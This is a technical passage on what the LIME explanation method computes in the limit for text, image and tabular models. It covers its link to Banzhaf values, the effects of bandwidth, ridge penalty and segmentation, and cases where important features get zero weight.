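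| Word | Attention weight | LIME | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.027 | 0.082 | 0.243 |
| film | 0.027 | 0 | −0.003 |
| dull | 0.010 | −0.030 | −0.061 |

Attention gives "film" the same weight as "superb" and doesn't show that "dull" lowers the output. LIME and the gradient rank the words in the same order here, but this isn't guaranteed. LIME's result also depends on the placeholder. If the placeholder had a score of 3 instead of 0, deleting a word would no longer be neutral, and "film" would get a negative coefficient.

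Lopardo and colleagues studied deeper networks only in an experiment. They trained a classifier with six layers of six heads each and compared LIME's coefficients for one review with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 after they took absolute values. One review is not enough to show that the one-layer formula also holds for deeper networks.

### Can a linear surrogate fit a transformer?

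*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that linear explanations such as LIME's can't describe transformers faithfully. The argument rests on a proof that transformers without position information cannot represent an additive model over texts of all lengths, apart from trivial cases. For example, if a text repeats one word ten times, an additive model adds the word's weight ten times. Attention weights sum to 1, so the transformer averages ten identical vectors and returns the same output as for a single copy.

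This conclusion is too strong for LIME. The proof compares texts of different lengths, whereas LIME only needs a good fit on versions of one document. If LIME replaces words with a placeholder, the length stays fixed, and the equal-attention model from the previous section is exactly additive. The objection is stronger when LIME removes the words, because the remaining words share all the attention.

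Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value and an importance, and combines them as the one-head model combines u_t and s_t. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method. Its advantage was less consistent when they tested rankings by deleting the top-ranked words from film reviews and measuring how quickly the prediction changed. For BERT, LIME scored 0.024 and the best SLALOM variant 0.023 (lower is better), while for GPT-2 the scores were 0.230 and 0.050. A linear surrogate can therefore rank words well even for a transformer, but not reliably.

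### What remains unproved for large language models

Proposition 2 also holds for a large language model if its output is a single bounded number. LIME's coefficients converge, and the comparison between two words keeps its meaning. But nobody has computed the expectations in the formula from a multi-layer network's weights, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could accumulate across layers. Even for one layer, they only conjecture that the result still holds with a moderate number of repeated words, and they leave open what happens when the model splits words into smaller tokens.

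LIME explains a numerical output, so applying it to a model that generates text requires a function that turns the text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several such functions, called scalarizers. Each scalarizer defines a different f and therefore a different limit explanation.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random sets of sentences from the material supplied with a question and fits a Lasso regression, without distance weights, to the log-odds of the model's original answer. Each sentence remains with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so without the Lasso's penalty its coefficient would converge to the mean log-odds with the sentence minus the mean without it. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 queries were enough for an accurate surrogate because only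 two sentences mattered and their effects were nearly additive. Linear surrogates were often quite faithful for Llama-3-8B in the paper's experiments, but no theorem establishes when this will hold.

Recent variants change what LIME estimates. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids repeated calls to a large model by querying a smaller open model to explain the large model's answer, so its coefficients converge to an explanation of the smaller model. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that deleting words produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, so *LIME-LLM* uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. The limit then depends on the explained model's average output over possible fillings, much as the tabular limit depends on averages within bins. Half of the fillings are designed to push the prediction towards another class, so a coefficient no longer measures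 the effect of a word's absence.

Mihaila and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on 150 texts and measured how well each explanation ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important. Their method scored 34% higher than LIME on film-review sentences and 135% higher on ungrammatical sentences. The second figure implies that LIME scored about 0.25, while a random ranking would score 0.5 and LIME's ranking in reverse about 0.75. Such a low score suggests a systematic mismatch, perhaps in the signs, rather than noise from ungrammatical sentences. Agreement with annotators also doesn't show whether an explanation describes the model correctly, because the model may rely on different words than people do.

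## What does LIME compute on images?

For images, LIME hides each superpixel independently with probability 1/2. The limit explanation has the same form as for text, but this independence makes it much easier to interpret. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the limit explanation for models that take an image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Let J_j be the set of pixels in superpixel j. Write ξ_u for the value of pixel u in the original image and ξ̄_u for its value in the replacement image. A perturbed sample x then has the pixel values

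x_u = z_j ξ_u + (1 − z_j) ξ̄_u for every pixel u in J_j.

A hidden superpixel (z_j = 0) therefore shows only the replacement, which is the superpixel's mean colour by default but can be a fixed colour such as black. In a colour image, the formula applies to each channel.

The theory assumes that the model is bounded, that there is no ridge penalty and that the superpixels are fixed in advance. The first two assumptions matter little. LIME queries the model on finitely many images, so the outputs it uses are bounded anyway, and with 1,000 samples (the default for images) and the default bandwidth, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 1%. The third assumption matters more, because every result describes the model relative to one particular segmentation. The proofs don't require superpixels to be connected patches of similar colour, so they also cover grids and hand-drawn regions.

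### The limit explanation

Proposition 2 of Garreau and Mardaoui has the same formula for β_j^f as the text case, and the constants c_d, σ_1, σ_2 and σ_3 depend on the α coefficients in the same way. Only the α coefficients themselves are different:

α_p = (1/2^d) Σ_{s=0}^{d} C(d − p, s) · ψ(s/d),

where C(d − p, s) is the number of ways to choose s superpixels out of d − p, and ψ(s/d) is again the weight of a sample with s parts missing.

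With unlimited bandwidth every weight is 1, and α_p is the probability that p given superpixels are all visible. For independent coin tosses this is 1/2^p, whereas for words in a long document it is about 1/(p + 1). Putting 1/2^p into the formulas gives c_d = 1/4, σ_1 = −1/2, σ_2 = 1 and σ_3 = 0. With σ_3 = 0, a superpixel's coefficient no longer involves the separate averages for all the others, and the formula reduces to

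β_j^f = 4 E[z_j f(x)] − 2 E[f(x)] = 2 (E[f(x) | j visible] − E[f(x)]).

Since superpixel j is visible in half of the samples, E[f(x)] lies midway between the average output with j visible and the average with j hidden. The coefficient is therefore

β_j^f = E[f(x) | j visible] − E[f(x) | j hidden].

Tabular LIME also gives a difference of two averages, but the second average has a more definite meaning on images because hiding a superpixel always replaces it with the same pixels.

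### The Banzhaf value

This difference has a name in cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide credit among players who achieve something together. A game assigns a value u(S) to every set S of players. The Banzhaf value of player j is the average change in u when j joins a set of other players, with every such set counting equally:

(1/2^(d−1)) Σ_S [u(S ∪ {j}) − u(S)],

where S runs over all sets that don't contain j. It generalises an index of voting power, which measures how often one voter's support changes the outcome. For image LIME, the players are the superpixels, and u(S) is the model's output when the superpixels in S are visible and the replacement covers the rest.

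Suppose a photograph of a husky has three superpixels, the head, the body and the snow, and the model returns the probability of "wolf".

| Other visible superpixels | Snow hidden | Snow visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| body | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| head | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| head and body | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.690 | 0.465 |

With unlimited bandwidth, LIME's coefficient for the snow is 0.465. The same calculation gives 0.315 for the head and 0.065 for the body.

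*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a result from Hammer and Holzman (1992) to show that LIME's regression returns the Banzhaf values if all subsets have equal weight and there is no penalty. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. It codes each feature as +1/2 when present and −1/2 when absent. Over all 2^d subsets, the product of the columns for any two features is +1/4 as often as −1/4, so the columns are orthogonal and the regression can compute each coefficient separately.

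The better-known Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, also averages these changes but gives every size of S the same total weight. LIME's fair coin flips rarely produce very small or very large sets. With 72 superpixels, more than 99% of its samples hide between 25 and 47. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that most of LIME's samples have sizes at which the Shapley formula gives each subset the least weight.

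In the husky example the two methods nearly agree. The Shapley values are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.07, and they add up to 0.86, the difference between the model's outputs with everything visible and with everything hidden. Shapley values always add up to this difference, a property called efficiency, but Banzhaf values need not. LIME's coefficients add up to 0.845.

### Does this hold at the default bandwidth?

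*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats each method as a matrix that turns the model's 2^d outputs into d coefficients. It reports almost no difference between LIME's matrix at default settings and the Banzhaf matrix, for 10 to 25 features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the norm used to measure the difference is only √(4d/2^d) for the Banzhaf matrix itself, which is 0.20 for 10 features and 0.002 for 25. With 25 features, two methods could give quite different coefficients even though their matrices differ by almost nothing in this norm. The paper's value for the image default also corresponds to ν ≈ 0.35 in the notation used here, rather than 0.25.

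A direct calculation supports this conclusion for typical photographs. Nearly all samples have about half their superpixels hidden, and hiding one more then multiplies the weight by roughly e^(−3.3/d). With 72 superpixels, this factor is 0.955. The weighting has nearly the same effect as raising the probability of keeping each superpixel from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.955) = 0.511. The default explanation is therefore very close to a Banzhaf value in which players join with probability 0.511 instead of 0.5. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) uses the term binomial index for averages of this kind. With only ten superpixels, the probability rises to about 0.57 and the approximation is rougher.

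The Banzhaf interpretation also gives a more realistic estimate of how many samples LIME needs. Liu and colleagues' estimator is almost the same as image LIME without distance weights, except that it draws each random subset together with its complement. They prove that for a fixed relative accuracy, the number of samples needs to grow only like d log d, whereas Garreau and Mardaoui's bound grows like d⁷. The constant depends on how far the model's outputs are from a linear function of the features. On eight tabular datasets with 8 to 241 features, 20 samples per feature gave a median error of at most about 3.5% of the length of the coefficient vector. For an image with 72 superpixels, LIME's default of 1,000 samples is about 14 per superpixel. The error would be larger if superpixels interact more strongly in an image classifier than features did in those tabular models, which they may.

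### A detector for a fixed shape

To check whether the formula gives sensible results, Garreau and Mardaoui apply it to a model that detects a fixed shape in a greyscale image. The model returns 1 if every pixel in the shape is brighter than a threshold τ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model detects the shape in an image, and LIME hides superpixels by replacing them with black. Hiding any superpixel that contains part of the shape then changes the model's output from 1 to 0. If the shape overlaps p superpixels, the output is the product of their 0/1 features, so it is 1 only when all p are visible.

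When p = 1, the whole shape lies inside one superpixel. That superpixel gets a coefficient of exactly 1 and all others get 0, at any bandwidth. For larger p, the unlimited-bandwidth formula gives the answer in two steps:

- For a superpixel that contains part of the shape, the average output is 1/2^(p−1) when it is visible, because the other p − 1 must be visible too, and 0 when it is hidden. Its coefficient is 1/2^(p−1).
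- For any other superpixel, the average output is 1/2^p in both cases, so its coefficient is 0.

The table compares these coefficients with those at the default bandwidth and with the Shapley values.

| Superpixels that the shape crosses | LIME, unlimited bandwidth | LIME, default bandwidth, 72 superpixels | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
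| 4 | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.125 |

At the default bandwidth, the superpixels outside the shape get coefficients that are negligible but no longer exactly zero. If the shape crosses two of ten superpixels, those two get 0.58 each and the other eight get 0.001 each.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the prediction on a digit from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They set τ to 0.5, used black as the replacement, kept the default ridge penalty and ran LIME five times with 1,000 samples per run. The coefficients clustered around the theoretical values, both for a shape inside one superpixel and for shapes that crossed several.

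Garreau and Mardaoui consider this division reasonable, since only the relevant superpixels receive credit. They also note that the credit is halved even if only a tiny part of the shape falls into the second superpixel. If 39 of a shape's 40 pixels are in one superpixel and one is in its neighbour, each superpixel gets 0.5. Had the segmentation algorithm drawn the boundary one pixel further over, the first would get 1 and the second 0, even with the same model and image.

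The division is equal because the detector is strict and requires the single pixel as much as the other 39. For a model that returned the fraction of the shape's pixels brighter than τ, the superpixels' coefficients would be 0.975 and 0.025. Real classifiers probably lie between these two extremes, because their output often falls gradually as parts of an object disappear.

For a strict detector, a fine segmentation also means that few samples show the whole shape. If the shape crosses 8 superpixels, only about 4 of 1,000 samples show all of it, and the coefficients of 0.008 are hard to distinguish from noise. If it crosses 12, nearly four in five runs contain no sample with the complete shape. In those runs, the model returns 0 for every sample, so all of LIME's coefficients are zero even though the model detects the shape in the original image.

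With the default mean-colour replacement, hiding a superpixel can also switch the detector on. This happens if a pixel of the shape is dark in the original but the superpixel around it is bright on average. Garreau and Mardaoui treat this case in their appendix. If that pixel alone prevents detection, and hiding any other superpixel leaves the shape unaffected, the superpixel gets a coefficient of −1. This coefficient is sensible because the superpixel's original content keeps the output at 0.

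### What happens when superpixels merge?

Game theory gives a partial rule for how LIME's coefficients change with the segmentation. *Explaining by Removing* describes the Banzhaf value's 2-efficiency property as immunity to the merging of players, meaning that if two players merge into one, the new player's value is the sum of their old values. Therefore, with unlimited bandwidth, when two superpixels merge, the new superpixel's LIME coefficient is the sum of their old coefficients, for any model.

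The coefficients of the other superpixels can still change. Suppose a shape crosses three superpixels, so that each has a coefficient of 0.25. After two of them merge, the combined superpixel has a coefficient of 0.5, as the rule requires. But the shape now crosses only two superpixels, so the third superpixel's coefficient also rises to 0.5, even though that superpixel is unchanged. Adding up the coefficients from a fine segmentation therefore doesn't, in general, give the coefficients LIME would compute on a much coarser one.

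An experiment on scanned documents shows how much the segmentation can matter in practice. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 neural network to sort scans into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. Their settings were close to the theory's, with black replacement, fair coin tosses and no penalty. They compared two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around pieces of text.

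| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between the coefficients from repeated runs. For the insertion score, Telnoff and colleagues revealed the regions in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's output rose. For the deletion score, they hid the regions in the same order and measured how quickly the output fell.

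Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores. Segmentations designed for documents did not always do better, though, since the plain grid had a worse deletion score than either superpixel algorithm. Part of the difference in stability probably comes from the number of regions. When Telnoff and colleagues kept the text boxes and divided the rest of the page into smaller and smaller regions, agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.62. The scores are hard to compare across segmentations because a large region reveals more of the page in a single step.

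Explanations based on text boxes also showed that the network relied partly on a shortcut, the identification codes printed on the documents, which are a known flaw of this dataset. Explanations based on superpixels often obscured this. The shape detector suggests one possible reason. Superpixels can split a code that a text box would keep whole, and if the network needs most of the code to recognise it, each piece gets only a small coefficient.

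### Linear models

For a model that is linear in the pixel values, f(x) = Σ_u λ_u x_u, Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's coefficient for superpixel j is

β_j^f = Σ_{u in J_j} λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u),

at every bandwidth. This is the amount by which the model's output changes when the original pixels take the place of the replacement.

They prove this by working through the α and σ coefficients, but the sampling formula gives a shorter argument. Substituting it into the model yields

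f(x) = f(ξ̄) + Σ_j z_j Σ_{u in J_j} λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u),

which is exactly linear in the 0/1 features, so least squares recovers it perfectly whatever the weights. The intercept is f(ξ̄), the model's output on the replacement image, and the intercept and coefficients together add up to f(ξ). For linear models, then, image LIME has the local accuracy that tabular LIME lacks.

The same argument works for any model that is a sum of functions, one per superpixel, even if those functions are not linear in the pixels. Each superpixel's coefficient is then its function's value on the original pixels minus the value on the replacement. The coefficient involves no averaging, unlike in the tabular case, because a superpixel has only two possible states.

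The replacement colour can change the coefficients considerably. For example, if a superpixel has four pixels with values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the model's coefficients for them are 2, 1, 0 and −1, LIME gives the superpixel a coefficient of 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 − 0.6 = 2.0 when the replacement is black. When the replacement is the pixels' mean value, 0.75, the coefficient is 0.30 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.5. The first coefficient measures how much the superpixel contributes compared with black, and the second measures how much its internal pattern contributes compared with a uniform patch of the same average brightness. If a model's coefficients are equal across a superpixel, mean replacement gives a coefficient of zero.

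Garreau and Mardaoui also checked the linear formula on an MNIST digit. They gave the model coefficients that increased towards the lower right corner, with some random noise, and ran LIME five times with default parameters and black replacement. The results matched the formula. LIME gave a coefficient of zero to one superpixel in that corner, where the model's coefficients were largest, because all of its pixels were already black. Hiding it left the image unchanged, so LIME could not measure how strongly the model would respond to brighter pixels there.

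## How does the bandwidth change which features receive weight?

The bandwidth ν determines the weight of each perturbed sample, so changing it can change a coefficient while the model stays the same. It can also make the coefficient of an important feature exactly zero. *Explaining the Explainer* first showed this for a variant of tabular LIME whose weights depend on the raw distance between the sample and the instance, π = exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/(2ν²)). The default weights depend instead on the number of mismatched bins, and with them the bandwidth has a different and usually much weaker effect.

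### Linear models under raw-distance weights

The theorem covers a linear model with slope a_j for column j. It assumes that LIME draws column j from a normal distribution with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ, that the bins are the exact quantiles of that distribution, and that there is no ridge penalty. Multiplying the normal density by the weight gives another normal curve, with mean and variance

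μ̃_j = (ν²μ_j + σ²ξ_j) / (ν² + σ²), σ̃² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²).

(The paper prints the second expression as σ̃ instead of σ̃², but its formulas only work if σ̃ is a standard deviation.) The shifted mean μ̃_j lies between the instance and the mean of the data, close to the instance when ν is small and close to the mean when ν is large.

Let l_j and r_j be the left and right edges of the instance's bin, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Theorem 3.1 uses two quantities:

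- α_j = Φ((r_j − μ̃_j)/σ̃) − Φ((l_j − μ̃_j)/σ̃), the share of the total weight that falls inside the bin
- θ_j = σ̃/√(2π) · [exp(−(r_j − μ̃_j)²/(2σ̃²)) − exp(−(l_j − μ̃_j)²/(2σ̃²))], which compares the height of the shifted curve at the two edges.

As the number of samples grows, the coefficient settles on

β_j = −a_j θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j)).

This is again a difference of two averages. Under the shifted curve, x_j has mean μ̃_j − θ_j/α_j inside the bin and μ̃_j + θ_j/(1 − α_j) outside it. Subtracting the second mean from the first and multiplying by the slope gives the theorem.

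### The critical bandwidth

The coefficient is zero when θ_j = 0, which happens when the shifted curve is equally high at both edges of the bin. The curve is symmetric, so its mean μ̃_j must then lie exactly in the middle of the bin. Solving for the bandwidth gives

ν² = σ² (2ξ_j − l_j − r_j) / (l_j + r_j − 2μ_j),

provided the right-hand side is positive. The slope doesn't appear in this condition, so a feature can vanish however strongly the model depends on it.

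With standard normal data, quartile bins and a slope of 1, an instance at ξ_j = 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674, whose middle is 0.337. The formula gives ν² = (0.5 − 0.337)/0.337 = 0.483, or ν ≈ 0.695. The table shows the coefficient at other bandwidths and the surrogate's prediction for the instance if this were the only column.

| Bandwidth ν | Shifted mean | Coefficient | Surrogate at the instance (model: 0.50) |
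|---|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.695 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

With an unlimited bandwidth, LIME compares the bin with all the data outside it, most of which lies lower, so the coefficient is positive. As the bandwidth shrinks toward zero, only the outside samples just beyond the nearest edge affect the coefficient. For an instance at 0.5, that edge is at 0.674, so the coefficient approaches 0.5 − 0.674 = −0.17. It is negative even though the model increases everywhere, because the nearest values outside the bin are higher than the instance's. An instance at 0.1 is closer to the lower edge, at 0, so its coefficient approaches +0.1.

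The last column shows that a narrow bandwidth makes the surrogate more accurate at the instance, so a user who tuned ν for accuracy there would choose a narrow bandwidth and get a negative coefficient for a feature with a positive slope. At wider bandwidths, the surrogate's prediction at the instance still differs from the model's. *Explaining the Explainer* proves that for linear models the surrogate's error at the instance generally does not approach zero, however many samples LIME draws.

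Critical bandwidths are common in this setting. With normal data and quartile bins, a column has one whenever the instance's value lies between 0.337 and 0.674 standard deviations from the mean, on either side. This range contains 24% of values, so with ten independent columns, 93% of instances have at least one column that gets zero weight at some bandwidth. The critical bandwidth is always below one standard deviation. A column has no critical bandwidth when the instance's value is in an outermost bin, because those bins have no outer edge and therefore no middle.

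The paper demonstrates the effect with f(x) = 10x_1 − 10x_2 on data with ten columns, in 20 runs of 10,000 samples each. At a bandwidth of ν = 1, the theoretical coefficients are about 11.4 for the first feature and −4.1 for the second, although the model depends equally strongly on both. At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient is zero but the first is not. The paper concludes that users shouldn't infer much from the size of the coefficients. Its theorem gives no rule for choosing ν.

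### What the bandwidth does under the default weights

The default weights treat all samples outside the instance's bin in column j alike, no matter how far outside it they lie. Changing the bandwidth ν therefore can't shift the comparison from distant bins to neighbouring ones. For additive models, as shown earlier, the bandwidth cancels out, so it can matter only if features interact.

To see how, recall that g(z) is the model's average output over samples with the 0/1 vector z. Let u record which of the other columns match the instance, and let Δ_j(u) be the change in g when column j moves from outside the instance's bin to inside it while u stays fixed. After weighting, each of the other columns matches independently with probability

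q = 1 / (1 + (p − 1)w), with w = e^(−1/(2ν²)).

The coefficient β_j^f is the average of Δ_j(u) over these random patterns. The bandwidth ν affects this average only through q, the probability that another column matches. With four bins, q approaches 0.25 as ν grows without limit and 1 as ν approaches zero.

A sign change requires only that Δ_j(u) is positive for some u and negative for others. Suppose a bank's model uses income and age. Being in the applicant's income bin raises the average score by 0.10 among people in the applicant's age bin and lowers it by 0.05 among people in the other age bins. The income coefficient is then 0.10q − 0.05(1 − q), where q is the share of weight on the applicant's age bin. This is zero at q = 1/3, or ν ≈ 1.11. With unlimited bandwidth the coefficient is −0.013, and at ν = 0.5 it is 0.057. Both are correct averages, but the negative one gives most of its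 weight to people in other age bins.

### The limit of a very small bandwidth

As ν approaches zero, q approaches 1 and only one pattern survives, the one in which all the other columns match. Without a ridge penalty, the coefficient becomes

β_j^f → g(1, …, 1) − g(1, …, 1, 0, 1, …, 1),

with the 0 in position j. This is the change in the averaged model when column j alone leaves its bin. Of all the values the bandwidth can produce, it is closest to what most people would call a local explanation.

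Reducing the bandwidth also shrinks the artifact in LIME's explanations of box-shaped rules. In the earlier example, the model returned 1 for applicants in the third income bin and the fourth age bin, and LIME gave a 22-year-old with an income of 62 an income coefficient of 0.215 at ν = 1. This coefficient falls to 0.096 at ν = 0.5 and approaches 0 as ν approaches 0. The age coefficient approaches −1/3, because moving the applicant to a random other age bin changes the model's output to 1 one time in three. However, the 51-year-old gets the same explanation as the 22-year-old at every bandwidth.

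The same limit holds for images, by a slightly different argument. When ν is tiny, a sample identical to the instance outweighs every sample with one hidden superpixel, and those outweigh every sample with two. The regression therefore fits the intact image and the d images with one hidden superpixel exactly, which gives d + 1 equations for d + 1 unknowns. The coefficient of superpixel j is then the drop in the model's output when only that superpixel is hidden. In the husky example, moving from unlimited bandwidth to this limit would raise the coefficients from 0.465 to 0.56 for the snow, from 0.315 to 0.46 for the head and from 0.065 to 0.16 for the body.

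Text is an exception because LIME always deletes at least one word, so it never queries the intact document. As the bandwidth shrinks, documents with one deletion determine the differences between the coefficients, and those with two deletions determine their overall level. The earlier tree, which returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything", still returns 1 after any single word is deleted from a review containing all three. If that review has 35 distinct words, every word's coefficient approaches 0.003, whereas "food" has a coefficient of 0.56 at the default bandwidth. A strictly local explanation can therefore miss all the reasons for a prediction when each is sufficient on its own. However, samples with a single deletion dominate for a document of this length only when the bandwidth ν is about 0.01 or less.

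Garreau and von Luxburg write that for tabular data every coefficient instead goes to zero as the bandwidth ν does, and call this straightforward to show, but it is false for the limit explanation. The bandwidth affects a coefficient only through the weighting of the other columns. With a single column, the coefficient is therefore the model's average output inside the instance's bin minus its average output outside, however small ν is. The claimed limit also conflicts with their own result that, for linear models, the size of the explanation does not depend on the bandwidth.

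### Why coefficients vanish in practice

Even so, the paper's plots for a kernel regressor on the wine data show coefficients dropping to zero at small bandwidths. Those runs used 1,000 samples and the default ridge penalty λ = 1, which together are enough to cause the drop.

For tabular data, the effect of the penalty is easy to calculate. The columns are uncorrelated after weighting, so with many samples the penalty multiplies the coefficient of column j by S/(S + λ), where

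S = n c^d q(1 − q)

is the weighted sum of squared deviations of z_j from its mean. The table shows the result for ten columns, four bins and 5,000 samples. The effective number of samples is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, a standard measure of how many equally weighted samples would carry the same information.

| Bandwidth ν | Effective number of samples | Share of the coefficient left after the penalty |
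|---|---|---|
| 2.74 (default) | 4,960 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 2,800 | 97% |
| 0.66 | 220 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |

Removing the penalty wouldn't fix the explanation at ν = 0.5, because two or three effective samples can't determine eleven coefficients. With only two columns, the penalty shrinks each coefficient by less than 1% at this bandwidth. The problem arises with many columns because LIME's sampling then rarely produces close neighbours.

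Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue that the ridge penalty should be removed. They use a surrogate that is linear in the original values, without bins, and show on a one-dimensional curve that λ = 1 badly flattens the fitted line when the kernel is narrow. They reason that ridge regression protects against noisy data, and a model's outputs contain no noise. This is right for their curve, where the points lie exactly on the function. With binned features, however, samples with the same 0/1 vector still have different outputs, and the regression can only treat those differences as noise.

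Tan and colleagues' analysis of image LIME centres on the same problem. They assume the weight exp(−s/σ²) for a sample with s hidden superpixels, with σ = 0.25, so each additional hidden superpixel divides the weight by about nine million. With 20 superpixels and 1,000 samples, every sample has at least two hidden superpixels in 98% of runs. The heaviest sample in a typical run has three or four hidden and a weight of about 10⁻²¹ or less. With a penalty of 1, weights this small make the coefficients practically zero, and their ranking depends on the few samples that happen to have the fewest hidden superpixels. In the experiments, the surrogate's R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

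Tan and colleagues also tested removing the weights and the penalty separately. Removing the weights made LIME's explanations clearly more stable at small σ. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because the regression still had too few samples with significant weight. This supports the view that the shortage of such samples causes the failure and the penalty determines what form it takes. The default weighting for images is far wider, so the analysis doesn't apply to it.

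### Sign changes in real explanations

At bandwidths between the two extremes, LIME's coefficients for real models can change sign. Garreau and von Luxburg plotted the coefficients of four wine features against the bandwidth, with 100 runs at each setting, and the third feature's coefficient changed sign. They call this worrying because such a coefficient may be large enough to be among those LIME shows the user. On the Yelp review mentioned earlier, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at ν ≈ 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, which is close to the default of 0.25.

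Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured how often changing the bandwidth changes the sign of a coefficient. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset (1,000 loan applicants, 20 features) and explained its predictions for the other 20% at two bandwidths. The first was the median distance between pairs of data points, a common rule of thumb, and the second was half of that. Halving the bandwidth changed the sign of one coefficient in five.

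The bandwidth may not cause all of these changes, since a coefficient near zero can also change sign between two runs at the same bandwidth. If the features were standardised, the median distance would be roughly 6.3. Under the default bins and weights, halving the bandwidth from that value would raise the matching probability q for a numerical column only from 0.252 to 0.260. This could reverse the signs of very few limit coefficients, so most of the changes would be sampling noise. If LIME ran without bins, halving the bandwidth would change the weights far more. In either case, a user who halved the bandwidth would see a fifth of the signs reversed.

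*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports no known, generally accepted criterion for choosing the bandwidth on real data. In its simulation with a known structure, smaller bandwidths recovered that structure more clearly. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly curved model calls for a small bandwidth, but that users rarely know the model's shape in advance.

In experiments by Visani and colleagues, widening the kernel made repeated runs agree better but lowered the surrogate's R². They therefore propose letting the user set a target R², such as 0.9, and searching for the widest kernel that reaches it. This works for their surrogate because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. With bins, however, narrowing the kernel can lower R². As ν shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to samples inside the instance's own bins, and the surrogate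 must give all of these the same value. If the model varies there, R² falls towards zero, and the search may find no suitable bandwidth.

### How local are the default settings?

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large bandwidth for tabular data, to avoid the range where coefficients collapse, and consider the default satisfactory. The default grows with the square root of the number of columns, d, so the least similar sample possible, one that differs from the instance in every bin, has the same weight whether there are five columns or fifty. That weight is e^(−2/3) ≈ 0.51 with their value of √(0.75d) and 0.41 with the slightly smaller 0.75√d given in the package's documentation, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

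The next table shows how far the default weights pull the average sample towards the instance.

| Data | Parts that differ from the instance, before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, 10 columns | 75% | 74% |
| Text, long document | 50% | 30% |
| Image, 72 superpixels | 50% | 49% |

For tabular data and images, LIME would return nearly the same limit explanation without the weights. The default weighting is noticeably local only on text, where the sampling scheme produces documents with few deletions, which receive more weight. A moderate change in ν therefore affects text explanations more, which is consistent with the sign change for "came" just below the default. Mardaoui and Garreau, unlike Garreau and von Luxburg, find the default unsatisfactory.

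Users can't get a more local tabular explanation by reducing the bandwidth alone. For the other columns to match the instance 90% of the time, ν would have to be about 0.39, and with ten columns the average weight would then be about 3 in a million. Tan and colleagues' remedy for images, which builds the weights into the sampling, would also work here. LIME could draw each column from the instance's bin with probability 0.9 and give every sample weight 1. About 500 of 5,000 samples would then differ from the instance in any given column. For surrogate errors of the same size, the standard error of a coefficient would be only about 1.5 times its value under the default settings.

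## When does a feature that matters receive zero?

Tabular LIME's limit explanation gives a coefficient of zero to every column that the model ignores, but it can also give zero to a column that the model relies on. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call this a one-way guarantee and find that many other importance scores offer no stronger guarantee.

A narrow bandwidth or a strong ridge penalty can also produce zeros, but those disappear when the user changes the setting. The zeros in this section come from the bins, the replacement image or interactions between features. They are part of the limit explanation, so more samples only make them appear more consistently. Raskutti and colleagues note that a stable importance score can still be the answer to the wrong question.

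### Four bins or five

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a column is zero whenever the mean of the instance's bin equals the average of the other bins' means, no matter how steep the model's slope is in that column.

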